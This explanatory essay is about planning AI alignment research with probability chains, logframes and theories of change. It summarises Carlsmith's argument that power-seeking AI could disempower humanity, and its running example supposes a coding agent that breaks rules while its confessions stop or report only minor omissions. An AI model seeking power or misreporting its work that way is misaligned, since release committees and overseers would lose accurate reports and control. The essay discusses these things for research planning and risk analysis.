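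Another measure, risk achievement worth, shows how much more likely the system is to fail if a given part has failed. Every link in a chain is equally important by this measure, because the chain fails if any link does. The honesty team's fourth link has the best odds of the five, but the project depends on it as much as on adoption.

The most practical measure for a research team is probably what Rausand calls the credible improvement potential, which is how much the system would gain if a part became as good as it realistically could, rather than perfect. The last column of the table suggests that adoption has by far the most room for improvement, but an outside team that can raise it only to 0.35 would add 0.003 to the total. Hwang's *A Hierarchy of Importance Indices* (2005) recommends giving priority to the more important parts when the budget is fixed, but a planner still has to check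 what each improvement would cost.

Importance measures also help a team decide which guesses to refine. Rausand suggests starting with rough estimates, calculating Birnbaum's measure, and looking for better data mainly on the parts that score highest. If the honesty team's estimate for adoption is off by 0.1, its total is off by 0.006. The same error in the fourth link changes the total by only 0.003. An afternoon with someone who has worked on a developer's training staff is therefore probably more useful than another week of reading about how training affects honesty.

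### A second route to adoption

So far, the method can reach a developer only through its training staff. Suppose a large hospital group might also refuse to buy any coding agent whose developer hasn't used the method, and that this has a 0.2 chance of leading to adoption, whatever the training staff think. Adoption now fails only if both routes fail, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The link's probability rises to 0.44 and the total to 0.026. Adding this unlikely second route helps nearly as much as raising the first route's probability to 0.5 would.

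The rule about weak links reverses for alternatives, where improving the stronger route helps more. Adding 0.1 to the stronger route brings adoption to 0.52, while adding it to the weaker one brings adoption to 0.51. The difference is small here, but it grows as the gap between the routes widens. A team with a promising contact and a hopeless one at a developer should usually concentrate on the promising one.

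The 0.44 figure also assumes that the two routes are independent, and they may not be. If the method makes coding agents noticeably slower, the training staff will reject it and the hospitals will lose interest too. If one problem can block both routes, the true figure is between 0.30 and 0.44.

### When two links share a cause

Links in a chain can share a cause as well. A developer under heavy commercial pressure is less likely to spend training time on an outsider's method. If it does adopt the method, it is also more likely to add later training that rewards speed and wears away the honesty. Suppose the pressure is low in half of all cases and high in the other half:

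| | Link 3 (adoption) | Link 4 (honesty lasts) | Both hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low pressure** | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| **High pressure** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| **Average** | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

The averages for the two links are the same as before. Multiplying them gives 0.18, but the probability that both links hold is 0.24. With the other three links unchanged, the overall probability is 0.024 rather than 0.018.

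The error came from using 0.6, the average over all developers, for the fourth link. That link only matters for developers that have adopted the method, and five-sixths of those are under low pressure. Among adopters, the honesty lasts with probability 0.8, so the correct total is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.024. Shared causes can also lower a total. If developers adopt the method mainly when their models lie a lot, and such models are the hardest to keep honest, the fourth link's probability would be below 0.6.

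The project's total is 0.045 when pressure is low and 0.003 when it is high, so nearly all of the expected benefit comes from the low-pressure half. If the team could find out early which developers are racing to release a model, it could avoid spending a year on one of them.

Dependence complicates the importance measures too. According to Rausand, the usual definition of Birnbaum's measure doesn't work when parts can fail from a common cause. Miziuła and Navarro point out in *Birnbaum importance measure for reliability systems with dependent components* that its definitions agree when parts are independent but become different concepts when they are dependent. In the honesty team's map, for example, making adoption 0.1 more likely under both kinds of pressure raises the total by 0.006, no more than improving the second link by 0.1 would. If the extra adopters are mostly under low pressure,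 like the existing ones, the total rises by 0.008. To work out how much a higher chance of adoption would raise the total, the team has to know which additional developers would adopt.

### When someone else has to fix the weakest link

The honesty team can't make a developer's training staff adopt anything. It may do best to hand that link to someone who can improve it, such as a former member of the training staff who could arrange a trial in a few weeks. It could also ask a developer to help design the experiments, which might delay the first link but would give the developer a reason to care about the result.

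A funder is often better placed than any single team to strengthen a weak link that many projects share. If ten of its projects depend on the same kind of adoption, raising the probability of adoption from 0.3 to 0.5 for all of them is worth ten times as much to the funder as to one team. The funder could pay for a group that tests outside methods on frontier models and reports the results in the form training staff want. No single team would find that worth doing, so without the funder the link could stay weak for years while every team improves its experiments.

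### What a low total means

A chance of 0.018 can be enough to justify a project if the harm it might prevent is large. A $900,000 project would break even if that harm would cost $50 million, and a serious attack on many hospitals at once could plausibly cost more. For harms that would kill many people, a much smaller chance could justify the work.

People can use large stakes to justify almost anything, though, so the team should check how much its conclusion depends on its guesses. If the true chance is a tenth of the estimate, the harm would have to cost $500 million to justify the project. Comparing projects that target the same harm is usually safer, because the stakes then cancel out. If a separate system for running security tests has a 0.1 chance of preventing the same attack for the same money, the honesty method is a poor choice however bad the attack would be.

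The team also won't spend all the money at once. Half the time it will learn at the first link that the method doesn't work, and can stop there. If the first two links hold, the chance that the other three also hold is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09. That is five times the original figure and a much better reason to pay for the expensive later stages.

The total counts only successes, but this project could also do harm. The chance that a developer adopts the method and the honesty then fails to last is 0.024 (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4), which is higher than the chance of success. If, in a quarter of those cases, the missing confessions reassure the committee and it approves a harmful release it would otherwise have stopped, the project has a 0.006 chance of causing harm, which cancels a third of its benefit.

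### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thinks people shouldn't reason like this at all. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he argued that almost anything looks unlikely if someone divides it into enough stages. His main example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 percent. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

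Yudkowsky accepted that a low forecast in August might not have been crazy. He objected to the 50 percent estimates for the late stages, which didn't allow for how much people would have learned about Trump if he had won the early ones. Yudkowsky also said that people forget there may be more than one way to reach a stage, and that they prefer moderate probabilities. Because of that preference, someone who wants a low answer can get one by adding stages, even if those stages add nothing new.

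The honesty team could easily make the last mistake. A careful colleague might split the fourth link into its two claims and give each a reasonable-looking 0.6. The link would fall to 0.36 and the total to 0.011, although nobody had learned anything about developers. To keep the link at 0.6, each claim would need to be about 0.77. The table's original numbers are also a little suspicious, because all five lie between 0.3 and 0.6, where people tend to place claims they are unsure about.

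One reply is to make the estimates truly conditional. Before giving a number for the fourth link, the team should imagine that a developer has already adopted its method and ask what kind of company would do that. Yudkowsky doubted that people can adjust far enough for events they have only imagined, so the team should also revisit its estimates as events occur. If the first two links hold and everyone on the team then feels the chance of success is nearer 0.3 than the 0.09 the table implies, the later numbers were probably too low from the start.

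The team should also look for alternative routes, as it did with the hospital group, and ask whether every link is necessary. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage to avoid the sixth, a fight at the party convention. But some plans have only one realistic route. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) replies to Yudkowsky, who had called Kaufman's estimate of the odds that doctors could one day revive a frozen person an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman had made each estimate conditional on the earlier steps and had looked for other routes, the best of which had less than a 0.1 percent chance.

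Kaufman admitted that an early version had so many categories labelled "other" that they added up to a 75 percent chance of failure. But Kaufman thought going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go better than they do. Businesses also use the method to predict how many people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, signing up and paying. Kaufman thought this worked much better than guessing the final number. However, businesses can measure each step on thousands of customers, while an alignment team may get only one attempt to persuade a developer.

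### Comparing the product with a direct estimate

A third reply is to estimate the overall probability directly and check whether the two answers agree. The honesty team could ask someone who hasn't seen the table how likely the project is to prevent a harmful release. If the answer is 10 percent, the five links would have to average about 0.63, but the team's numbers average about 0.45. The team and the other person can then discuss whether the table leaves out a route, or whether the other person forgot that a developer has to adopt the method.

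Direct estimates are biased too, in the opposite direction. Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, asked 215 doctors about outcomes that needed two things to go right. Obstetricians, for example, estimated the chance that a baby lying in a difficult position would turn during labour and the mother would then deliver it vaginally. Overall, 78 percent of the doctors rated the whole sequence at least as likely as one of its two steps, which is impossible unless the other step is certain. Their direct estimates for the sequence averaged 13 to 20 percentage points higher, depending on the group, than the product of their estimates for the two steps.

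Arkes and colleagues asked one group about the separate steps first, hoping this would help, but 70 percent still made the mistake. Across all three groups, only one doctor gave the exact product. So somebody has to multiply the links' probabilities as well as think about each link. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) found that people overestimated the combined probability less when they had a memory aid showing the probability of each part, which is another reason to write the numbers next to the links.

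Direct forecasts often conflict with estimates built from separate parts, at least when people predict somebody else's decision, as the team does at the adoption link. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) asked 96 people in April 2019 to make three such predictions, including whether Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call an election within 30 days. Participants first gave a direct forecast. They then estimated how likely success would have to be for May to act, and how likely it actually was. About 30 percent of the direct forecasts contradicted the same person's answers to those two questions.

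The honesty team could ask similar questions about the training staff. If the staff would try the method only when they see at least a 60 percent chance that it works without making the model less capable, and the evidence so far would persuade them of only 40 percent, they will probably refuse. The team would then know that it needs better evidence on capability, which it couldn't have learned from a direct guess of 0.3.

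### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind in AI safety estimates a danger, not the effect of a project. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, worked at Open Philanthropy and asked how likely it was that AI systems seeking power would permanently destroy humanity's potential by 2070. The argument had six premises, each conditional on the ones before. Open Philanthropy later paid for 21 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predictions, to review it, as Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* records. The middle column gives Carlsmith's probabilities and the last gives the superforecasters' medians:

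| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build very capable AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
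| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **about 5%** | **about 0.2%** |

Carlsmith considered these numbers uncertain. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent, and by May 2022 Carlsmith's overall estimate had risen above 10 percent. Carlsmith also warned that people may not adjust enough for the assumption that the earlier premises are true, that the number of premises can affect the answer, and that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. As a check, Carlsmith wrote a version with three premises, which also came to about 5 percent. The agreement is weak evidence because Carlsmith chose both sets of numbers and tried to make them consistent.

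One reviewer, Nate Soares, thought that much of Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate came from how the argument was divided into premises. He noted in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will give each premise a probability near one half. Multiplying those probabilities gives about 1.5 percent for six premises and 12.5 percent for three, and Carlsmith's estimate lies between them. Soares's own estimates were 77 percent with three premises and 69 percent with six.

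Those last two figures roughly measure how much the splitting matters. Going from three premises to six lowered Soares's estimate by eight percentage points, but his estimate and Carlsmith's differed by 72 points on the same three premises. Most of their disagreement was therefore about AI, including how soon it will arrive and how hard it is to make safe.

The superforecasters' answers show a larger effect. Their overall forecast that all six premises would hold was 1 percent, five times the product of their medians. Yudkowsky would predict a gap in that direction, though medians from different people don't have to multiply to the overall median even if everyone reasons perfectly. Both the forecast and the product are well below Carlsmith's estimate, so the superforecasters were less worried because of their answers on the separate premises, not because of multiplication. They thought the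 first three premises were more likely than Carlsmith did and the last three much less likely. Someone who saw only Carlsmith's 5 percent and the superforecasters' 1 percent would not have known that the disagreement worth discussing was whether people would contain the damage.

Soares also objected to Carlsmith's check on framing, which restated the argument as reasons that humanity will be fine. In that version, humanity survives if any one premise fails, so moderate probabilities make survival look nearly certain. Soares preferred a chain for the opposite conclusion, in which survival needs several things to go right. For example, humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent would give a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that humanity might not need all three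 to survive, so this chain could be too pessimistic for the same reason that the other might be too optimistic.

In a broader reply published with Soares's comments, Carlsmith argued that some claims do require many separate things to happen. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them deserves a tiny probability. If one underlying fact makes several steps more likely, Carlsmith would make that fact its own premise, such as "Trump is a really effective campaigner". The honesty team could do the same with commercial pressure by adding it to the map before the adoption link and estimating the later links separately for low and high pressure.

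## How tidy linear maps mislead: the record from international development

Putting numbers on links only helps if the map contains the right links, and people make fairly predictable mistakes when they draw maps. Most of the evidence on these mistakes comes from foreign aid, where agencies have used the logframe for more than fifty years. In *Logical Frameworks*, Gasper (2000) traced the logframe's first thirty years using agencies' own reviews, published studies and interviews.

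Gasper complained that funders were slow to evaluate the method's effects, so nobody can say how much it helped or harmed aid projects. The surveys also relied mostly on senior officials, project managers and consultants, and seldom asked the people the projects were for. Gasper thought this made the published accounts too favourable.

### Rise, decline and relaunch

In 1979 Practical Concepts Incorporated was still promoting the logframe as a "scientific approach" to design and evaluation. USAID's staff were less sure, and their interest had dipped during the 1970s. In a 1987 review for the agency, Solem called frequent misuse the logframe's "great disappointment". The logframe lost prestige again in the late 1980s, then returned under new names a decade later.

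Other agencies were adopting the logframe anyway. The British aid ministry did so in 1986, the year Cracknell and Rednall reported to the ministry on the experience of agencies in Europe and North America. They saw advantages, but warned that the logframe would help only if trained people used it thoughtfully and from the start of a project. In 1994 Heard, a British official, wrote that the ministry had introduced the logframe "by edict" and had not seen the benefits, and that it had become "a set of boxes filled in, usually at the last minute", to get money. The ministry then began a major effort to improve how staff used it.

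The German agency GTZ had tried to solve this problem in about 1980. It developed a workshop method called ZOPP, a German acronym for objectives-oriented project planning, because USAID's matrix came with few instructions for working out what to write in it. Before filling in the matrix, a group led by an outside moderator listed the people involved and their views, drew a tree of the problem's causes and effects, turned it into a tree of objectives, and chose a branch they could act on. If an outside condition was bad enough to ruin the project (a "killer factor"), they were supposed to redesign the project or drop it. According to a workshop report by FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, the method was appealing because staff and partners cooperate more smoothly once they have agreed on clear objectives.

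GTZ's own reviews from the mid-1990s were mixed. Many people said ZOPP had made objectives clearer and involved more people. But teams often skipped the analysis of who was involved, or did it and ignored the results. The workshops became rituals, and for years only headquarters staff attended the first and most important one. GTZ eventually demoted ZOPP to one set of tools among many. Better instructions had helped, but people still followed the steps mechanically.

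By then almost every aid funder used the logframe, and most made it compulsory. Sweden's agency, Sida, had long avoided numerical targets but adopted the full method in 1993, and the World Bank followed in the mid-1990s. Sida imposed the logframe on partners in Zambia and Zimbabwe before its own staff had mastered it, which in some cases seriously disrupted their work together.

### A bad logframe for the honesty team

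The recurring failures are easier to see in an example. Suppose a funder wants a logframe from the honesty team by Friday, and the team writes this:

| | Objective | Indicator | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Safer AI systems | Fewer reported AI incidents | |
| **Purpose** | Improved honesty practices at frontier developers | Two developers adopt the method by 2028 | Developers stay committed to safety |
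| **Outputs** | A training method, a paper and code | One paper, one workshop, 500 downloads | Developers will read the research |
| **Inputs** | Two researchers and computing time for a year | Money spent | The team implements the project properly |

Every required cell in the table seems to be filled in, and a busy reviewer might well approve it. The comparisons below are analogies, because the evidence comes from aid projects and doesn't show how often alignment teams make the same mistakes.

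### Filling boxes

Solem found that people at USAID thought about what to put in the boxes and neglected the links between them. Gasper quotes a British example in which the objective was to send three fisheries experts to a country to promote fishery development. This mixes the inputs, activities and purpose, and leaves out how the experts' presence would lead to more fish.

One way to recognise the problem is to read the matrix aloud from the bottom, with "so" between the rows. "We will publish a paper, so frontier developers will improve their honesty practices" obviously leaves out how the paper would lead developers to change.

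Approving adjectives are another warning sign. Gasper criticised a Sida example from 1998 for describing its intended results as "better", "improved" or "effective", which assumed that the changes would do good. The honesty team's "improved honesty practices" has the same fault. If a developer trains its model to confess and then drops its other checks, it isn't clear that anything has improved. The intended result could instead be "One developer uses the method on a model it releases", which describes the change without assuming it is good.

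### Jamming

USAID staff used the word "jamming" for crowding too many steps into four levels. Applicants have to get from a year's work to an inspiring goal in a few rows, so they skip the steps in between. Vogel interviewed staff at 25 organisations for *Review of the use of 'Theory of Change' in international development* (2012), written for the British aid ministry, and many of them called this gap the "missing middle".

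In the honesty team's logframe, a single step leads from the method to its use by developers. The full map breaks that step into three links: the method must work on frontier models, a developer must adopt it, and the honesty must survive later training. With the team's invented probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6 for these links, the step has about a 7 percent chance of holding.

The usual remedy is to add rows, and USAID's handbook of modifications already allowed this in about 1973. In 1997 GTZ settled on a particularly useful division into what a project makes available, what people do with it, and how they benefit. For the honesty team, these would be a tested method, a developer using it, and a release committee that gets reliable reports.

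Jamming also encourages people to choose indicators that their project can barely affect. A USAID-funded workforce-planning project in Jamaica used national unemployment as its goal indicator, though much stronger forces determine that figure. Gasper would have followed the people the project dealt with and compared them with similar people it hadn't reached. "Fewer reported AI incidents" is an equally poor indicator, since reports could rise because more people use AI. The team would learn more by asking a release committee which decisions it changed after reading the model's reports.

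### Casual assumptions

According to Gasper, aid staff commonly wrote "proper implementation" in the assumptions column, restated the project's own hypothesis there, or left it blank. Vogel found that in weak logframes the assumptions column had become a "too hard" column. Her crude example was the assumption "Policymakers will read the research". If they don't, the team treats the problem as outside its project.

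"Developers will read the research" is almost the same sentence. It is also too weak to support the step above it, because a developer's training staff could read the paper carefully and still decide the method takes too much training time. The funder would learn much more from the assumptions on the team's list, such as that no developer already has a better method in-house.

One way to recognise a casual assumption is to ask what the team would do if it turned out to be false. If the team would carry on as before, the assumption is either unimportant or one nobody has thought about.

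Gasper partly blamed the layout. Assumptions are in the last column, and most people were tired by the time they had worked through the indicators and reached it. Some agencies tried to make the column more prominent. But staff also had reasons to avoid it, because a serious doubt could delay a project when they were in a hurry to spend the money and keep their jobs. Gasper thought it would help more to put a motivated group in charge of checking the assumptions. In the 1990s, for example, social planners working with the British aid ministry used the column to raise questions that engineers and economists had been able to brush aside. The honesty team could give this job to someone who has worked on a developer's training staff.

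### Tunnel vision

Simister and Garbutt (2015), in *The logical framework*, a guide from the British training organisation INTRAC, warn that evaluators who measure a project against its stated objectives may overlook unexpected changes, good or bad. The danger grows when people are rewarded for hitting the indicators. Gasper cites police forces judged on how many crimes they solved, where some officers found it easier to invent crimes and solve them on paper.

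Everything in the honesty team's logframe leads to safer AI, but the logframe leaves out at least two arrows. One leads to false reassurance, which the team found when it drew its full map. In that case, the confessions stop while the rule-breaking continues.

The other missing arrow leads to faster deployment. A developer that can ask its coding agent what it skipped may decide that it needs fewer human reviewers, release the agent a month earlier, or let it approve more of its own code. This could be reasonable if the reports are accurate, but if the agent reports small omissions and misses the serious ones, the developer has removed the people who might have caught them. Both arrows start with adoption, so either outcome would count as a success on the team's indicator.

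A map with this fault usually has no box for an unwanted outcome. The honesty team could add one for each missing arrow and choose something to measure, such as the hours of human review before each release. Vogel describes British aid staff in the Democratic Republic of Congo who did this for a road-building programme. Earlier programmes had built roads without clearly helping people, so the staff asked what else would have to happen for people to benefit. They also recognised that better roads would increase the timber trade, and planned to monitor the resulting harm. The programme was then too new to show whether this better planning led to better results.

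### Lock-frame

"Lock-frame" is a pun for a logframe matrix that nobody updates. USAID's evaluation officers told Solem that people often treated the logframe as a blueprint they couldn't alter. GTZ staff were reluctant to change it because they feared appearing to admit a mistake, felt tied to their partners, and didn't want another round of approvals. Simister and Garbutt add that a logframe often serves as a contract, so staff feel obliged to carry out the original activities.

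A team can spot an outdated map by comparing its date with the date of the last important news. Suppose no developer has committed computing time to a trial by the end of June 2027. The honesty team had planned to respond by finding outside evaluators to run its tests. But the logframe lists a workshop as a target, so the team spends the summer organising one and states in its final report that it met its target.

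The format doesn't make this inevitable. USAID's handbook included a version that showed the original plan and the current situation side by side. Valters (2015), in *Theories of Change*, mentions a British-funded programme in Nigeria that went through at least a dozen working versions of its logframe. But a funder has to allow such changes, so before the grant starts, the honesty team should agree with its funder on which ones it can make without asking.

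### Writing the matrix last

Many of these problems are worse when people write the logframe after designing the project. Cracknell and Rednall warned against this in 1986, and Heard found people doing it at the British ministry eight years later. Simister and Garbutt have worked with people who develop a logframe over a long period with everyone involved, and others who complete it an hour before the deadline.

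A logframe written after a decision can't improve it. USAID's handbook acknowledged that a logframe doesn't ensure that a project is the best way to reach its goal unless the planners choose to explore alternatives. The simplest test is therefore to ask what the team changed because of the map. Writing the Friday logframe changed nothing, but when the honesty team worked backwards from a harm, it added measurements of false confessions and considered running the security tests on a separate system.

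Some aid organisations kept one set of goals for themselves and others for their funders. This "double book-keeping" is understandable, but a funder may be reading a map that the organisation doesn't use in its own work.

### Something is better than nothing

Agencies kept using the logframe despite these complaints, partly because the alternative was often worse. Cracknell and Rednall pointed out that officials previously had to search long documents for a project's objectives. A one-page summary helped busy senior staff and people new to a project, and gave everyone something to discuss. It was also simple enough for an agency to require, and there was so much room for improvement that even an imperfect logframe would probably help.

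Simister and Garbutt say that many people at INTRAC remember how the logframe changed projects that had never properly considered how their activities would lead to the results they wanted. They have also met many people who like using it, including in developing countries. Even a poor logframe can help a reviewer. A reviewer who sees "Developers will read the research" can ask which developers, and why they would act on it. The reviewer might not notice the gap in a long proposal that never mentions the issue.

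Solem argued that the logframe was a good tool and that the problems came from people misapplying it. Gasper answered by applying the logframe's reasoning to its own introduction. An agency that introduces the logframe assumes that its staff will have the time, skill and motivation to use it well. Where they don't, this may be a killer assumption, and more training won't necessarily solve the problem.

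Gasper accepted that a logframe is better than nothing, provided it is good and people use it sensibly. It can serve as a sketch or a reminder, but it does more damage as a binding contract. It also suits a project to build houses better than one to strengthen communities, because planners know more about what makes a house stand up and have more control over it. Alignment research is more like strengthening communities, since its methods are new and other people decide whether to use them. The honesty team can reasonably give a funder a one-page chart, as long as the chart doesn't dictate what the team does next.

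### Theories of change as the cure

By 2012 many aid workers hoped theories of change would bring back the careful thinking that the logframe was meant to prompt. Most of Vogel's interviewees found the approach energising, but several said the theories they had seen were superficial and mechanical. People also strongly objected to making them compulsory, because they expected to end up writing them just to comply. Vogel thought it was too early to say whether the hoped-for benefits were appearing.

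Two years later, most donors required theories of change, according to Valters's *Theories of Change in International Development* (2014). Valters studied how The Asia Foundation, an international development organisation, used them in Nepal, Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Timor-Leste. Staff used them to explain their work, learn from it and account for it to donors, and these purposes conflicted. To learn, staff needed to be able to say that a theory was wrong, but changing it could cause trouble with the donor who had paid for it.

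In Sri Lanka, for example, the foundation supported mediation of local disputes. It claimed in its theory of change that this would improve access to justice, social harmony and relations between the state and society. There was little evidence for the last two, but relations between state and society were a priority of the British aid ministry, which funded the work. In Nepal, staff and even the mediators came to repeat poorly supported claims of this kind when they talked about the programme. One British aid adviser told Valters that theories of change had become another "corporate stick to beat people with".

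Some staff did find the approach useful. A manager who had worked in Timor-Leste said it led to deeper questions about later proposals, such as a youth group's plan to campaign against illegal logging. A director in the Philippines, who might go through three versions of a theory in a day, said the exercise was useful partly because the office never had to publish the result.

Green (2014), in *The best evidence yet on how Theories of Change are being used*, thought Valters's study helped to answer whether theories of change would end up like the logframe. The study covers only one organisation, the Asia Foundation, and doesn't measure whether the theories improved its programmes. The Foundation was also unusually interested in the method, and later helped pay for Valters's 2015 report. If an enthusiastic organisation had these difficulties, less willing ones probably had them too.

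In that report, Valters described theories of change that went unused after the project started or rested on weak, selective evidence. Such theories could give people "a misleading sense of security" about how carefully anyone had examined a programme. Valters also objected to calling a theory of change a roadmap, because this repeats the logframe's assumption that planners can see the whole route in advance.

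A longer document may even make a weak link harder to notice. The honesty team could replace "Developers will read the research" with two pages on the industry's growing interest in honest models, including quotes from several companies' public commitments. The new document would look much better than the Friday logframe, but the team still wouldn't have asked anyone on a training staff whether they would use the method.

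The Philippine office's experience suggests keeping a private working map that the team can change whenever it learns something. The team can base the funder's version on this map, but should send an update whenever a change affects what the grant is paying for, so that it doesn't end up, like the Philippine office, showing the funder one map while working from another.

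## Maps that allow for feedback, several actors and surprise

The honesty team's internal map is still a chain in which each person acts once and nobody responds to what happens later. People who have traced how research came to be used in other fields disagreed about much, but they rarely found a process this orderly.

### How research has reached use

In the mid-1960s the US Department of Defense set out to learn what its spending on research had bought. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of specialists examined 20 recent weapon systems and other major pieces of equipment, looked for technology that older equipment had lacked, and traced it back to its sources. They documented 710 "events", each a new idea and the work of testing it. About 91 percent were research in technology rather than science. The teams found very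 little recent use of undirected basic research, which scientists do to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem. In more than 85 percent of the technological events, people working on an application had already defined the problem.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for a lot of undirected research, commissioned a study that supported the opposite view. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) looked at five innovations, including the video tape recorder and the contraceptive pill. About 70 percent of the events it covered were research with no particular application in mind, according to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), and this research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The history of magnetic ferrites, which early computers used for memory, started with crystal chemistry in 1895.

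The Hindsight teams counted only contributions made after the Second World War, while the TRACES researchers went back as far as the 1850s. In Hindsight's own data, directed basic research typically took about nine years to reach the design of a weapon, but some undirected research took 20 years or more. Because Hindsight studied equipment from the 1950s and 1960s and ignored everything before 1945, it was bound to miss much of the undirected research behind that equipment.

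The article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine defends the shorter period because, for each system, the teams found fewer and fewer events as they looked back beyond five years before development began. That is some evidence, but the teams had about three months for each system and relied on old files and people's memories, so they would probably have found fewer old events anyway. The article also describes other differences that may matter more. The TRACES researchers studied new civilian technologies and stopped counting events at the moment of innovation, which left out later engineering. Each TRACES team also used its own judgment to classify events, so part of the disagreement may come from how the teams labelled them.

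Each sponsor got an answer that favoured its own kind of spending. In *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, Lane (2023) sides with the Department of Defense and accuses the National Science Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit Hindsight before its results were final.

The dispute shows why checking a theory of change on a fixed date can mislead. A funder that looks for results after three years will mostly find uses of research that somebody had requested. This is a reason to prefer requested research if very capable AI could arrive within a few years, but it doesn't show that other research is worth less.

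Hindsight also found that research often came after the decision to build a system. For the Lance missile, about 41 percent of the events happened after development had started, and for the Minuteman II the figure was 60 percent. In at least three cases, including the Lance, development went ahead after mistaken assurances that the necessary knowledge already existed. Engineers discovered what they were missing while they were building the system, and that prompted new research. The typical system also drew on 100 to 150 contributions that the teams could identify, so a map with one chain from one project to one missile would have left out nearly all of them.

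### 3,709 pathways

A much larger collection of cases comes from the UK, where the higher education funding bodies assessed universities in 2014 partly on what their research had done for people outside academia. Universities described this in four-page case studies, which would determine about £1.6 billion of public funding over the next five years. King's College London and Digital Science's *The nature, scale and beneficiaries of research impact* (2015) used text-mining software on 6,679 of these case studies and counted 3,709 unique pathways to impact.

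Each of the 3,709 "pathways" is a combination of three labels: the field of research, the subject under which the university submitted the case, and a topic of impact, such as transport or clinical guidance. The labels don't record who read the research or what they did next, so a planner can't copy a pathway. The 149 fields, 36 subjects and 60 topics allow 321,840 possible combinations, and a large and varied collection of cases was always likely to contain thousands of them. The count supports the modest conclusion that research from many fields has many kinds of use, but it doesn't show that there are 3,709 different causal routes.

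The analysts acknowledged other limits of their material. The language of the case studies was "universally positive" because universities were competing for money. Universities also chose which cases to submit, and avoided some kinds of impact because the rules seemed ambiguous. King's College London and Digital Science stress that they analysed what people wrote about impact, not impact itself.

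### The trouble with tracing successes

Hindsight, TRACES and the UK case studies all start from something that worked. So does a sequel to Hindsight. In *Enhancing Army Science and Technology*, Chait, Lyons and colleagues (2007) used the sequel's results to explain the successful development of a tank, a helicopter and two missiles.

A study of only adopted methods can't show whether a condition they share helped get them adopted. Suppose someone traces ten alignment methods that developers have adopted and finds that nine of the teams had a friend on the developer's staff. Those friends may have mattered, but if nine in ten of the teams whose methods nobody adopted also had a friend there, having one made no difference. Hindsight's director accepted that, because the project had studied only successes, it couldn't show that the conditions it found would ensure success elsewhere.

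A study that starts from grants is more likely to include research that led nowhere. Project Retrosight examined 29 grant-funded projects on heart disease and stroke in Australia, Canada and the UK. According to a summary by SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, clinical research had more effect on society over 15 to 20 years, while basic research had more effect on other academics. This fits Project Hindsight's findings fairly well, though 29 projects in one area of medicine are a small sample, and a longer period might again favour basic research.

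These studies are therefore poor guides to what makes a project succeed. They are better evidence that successful research often had many contributors and some back and forth with the people who used it.

### Choosing a format

In 1991 the economist Nathan Rosenberg wrote, "Everyone knows that the linear model of innovation is dead." Such declarations later became something of a ritual, according to *After Basic and Applied Research*. They also leave planners without an alternative model to draw.

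In *Using Programme Theory to Evaluate Complicated and Complex Aspects of Interventions*, Patricia Rogers (2008) borrows a distinction between simple, complicated and complex problems from the health policy researchers Sholom Glouberman and Brenda Zimmerman. A simple problem is like following a recipe, which works nearly every time. A complicated problem is like sending a rocket to the moon, which takes many kinds of expertise, but one success makes the next more likely. A complex problem is like raising a child, where experience helps but each child is different and the outcome stays uncertain.

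Rogers applies these labels to parts of a programme rather than the whole. For example, the campaign against river blindness in Africa was complicated to run because it involved eleven governments, four international sponsors and many companies and charities. But scientists knew which worm caused the disease and how to interrupt its life cycle, so everyone could work from the same simple causal chain.

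Rogers identifies five features that a simple chain handles badly. The honesty project has all of them:

| Feature | Label | In the honesty project | What to draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several organisations share the work | Complicated | A developer and an outside evaluator must both act | A map of the people involved |
| Two strands must both succeed | Complicated | The model must become honest and stay good at its job | Two chains that join |
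| Different routes work in different places | Complicated | Training staff persuade one developer, hospital customers another | A chain for each setting |
| Results affect their own causes, or a small change tips the balance | Complex | A delayed release changes how staff train the next model | A feedback loop |
| Outcomes emerge during the work | Complex | A developer finds a use for the reports that nobody planned | A short map with dates for revising it |

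The feature with two strands is easy to overlook. In a service for new mothers that Rogers describes, staff wanted parents to delay solid food until a baby was at least four months old, and also to feel confident. Pushing the advice on food too hard could damage that confidence, so staff drew a strand for each goal to remind themselves to balance the two. The honesty team has the same difficulty if training a model to confess makes it worse at coding.

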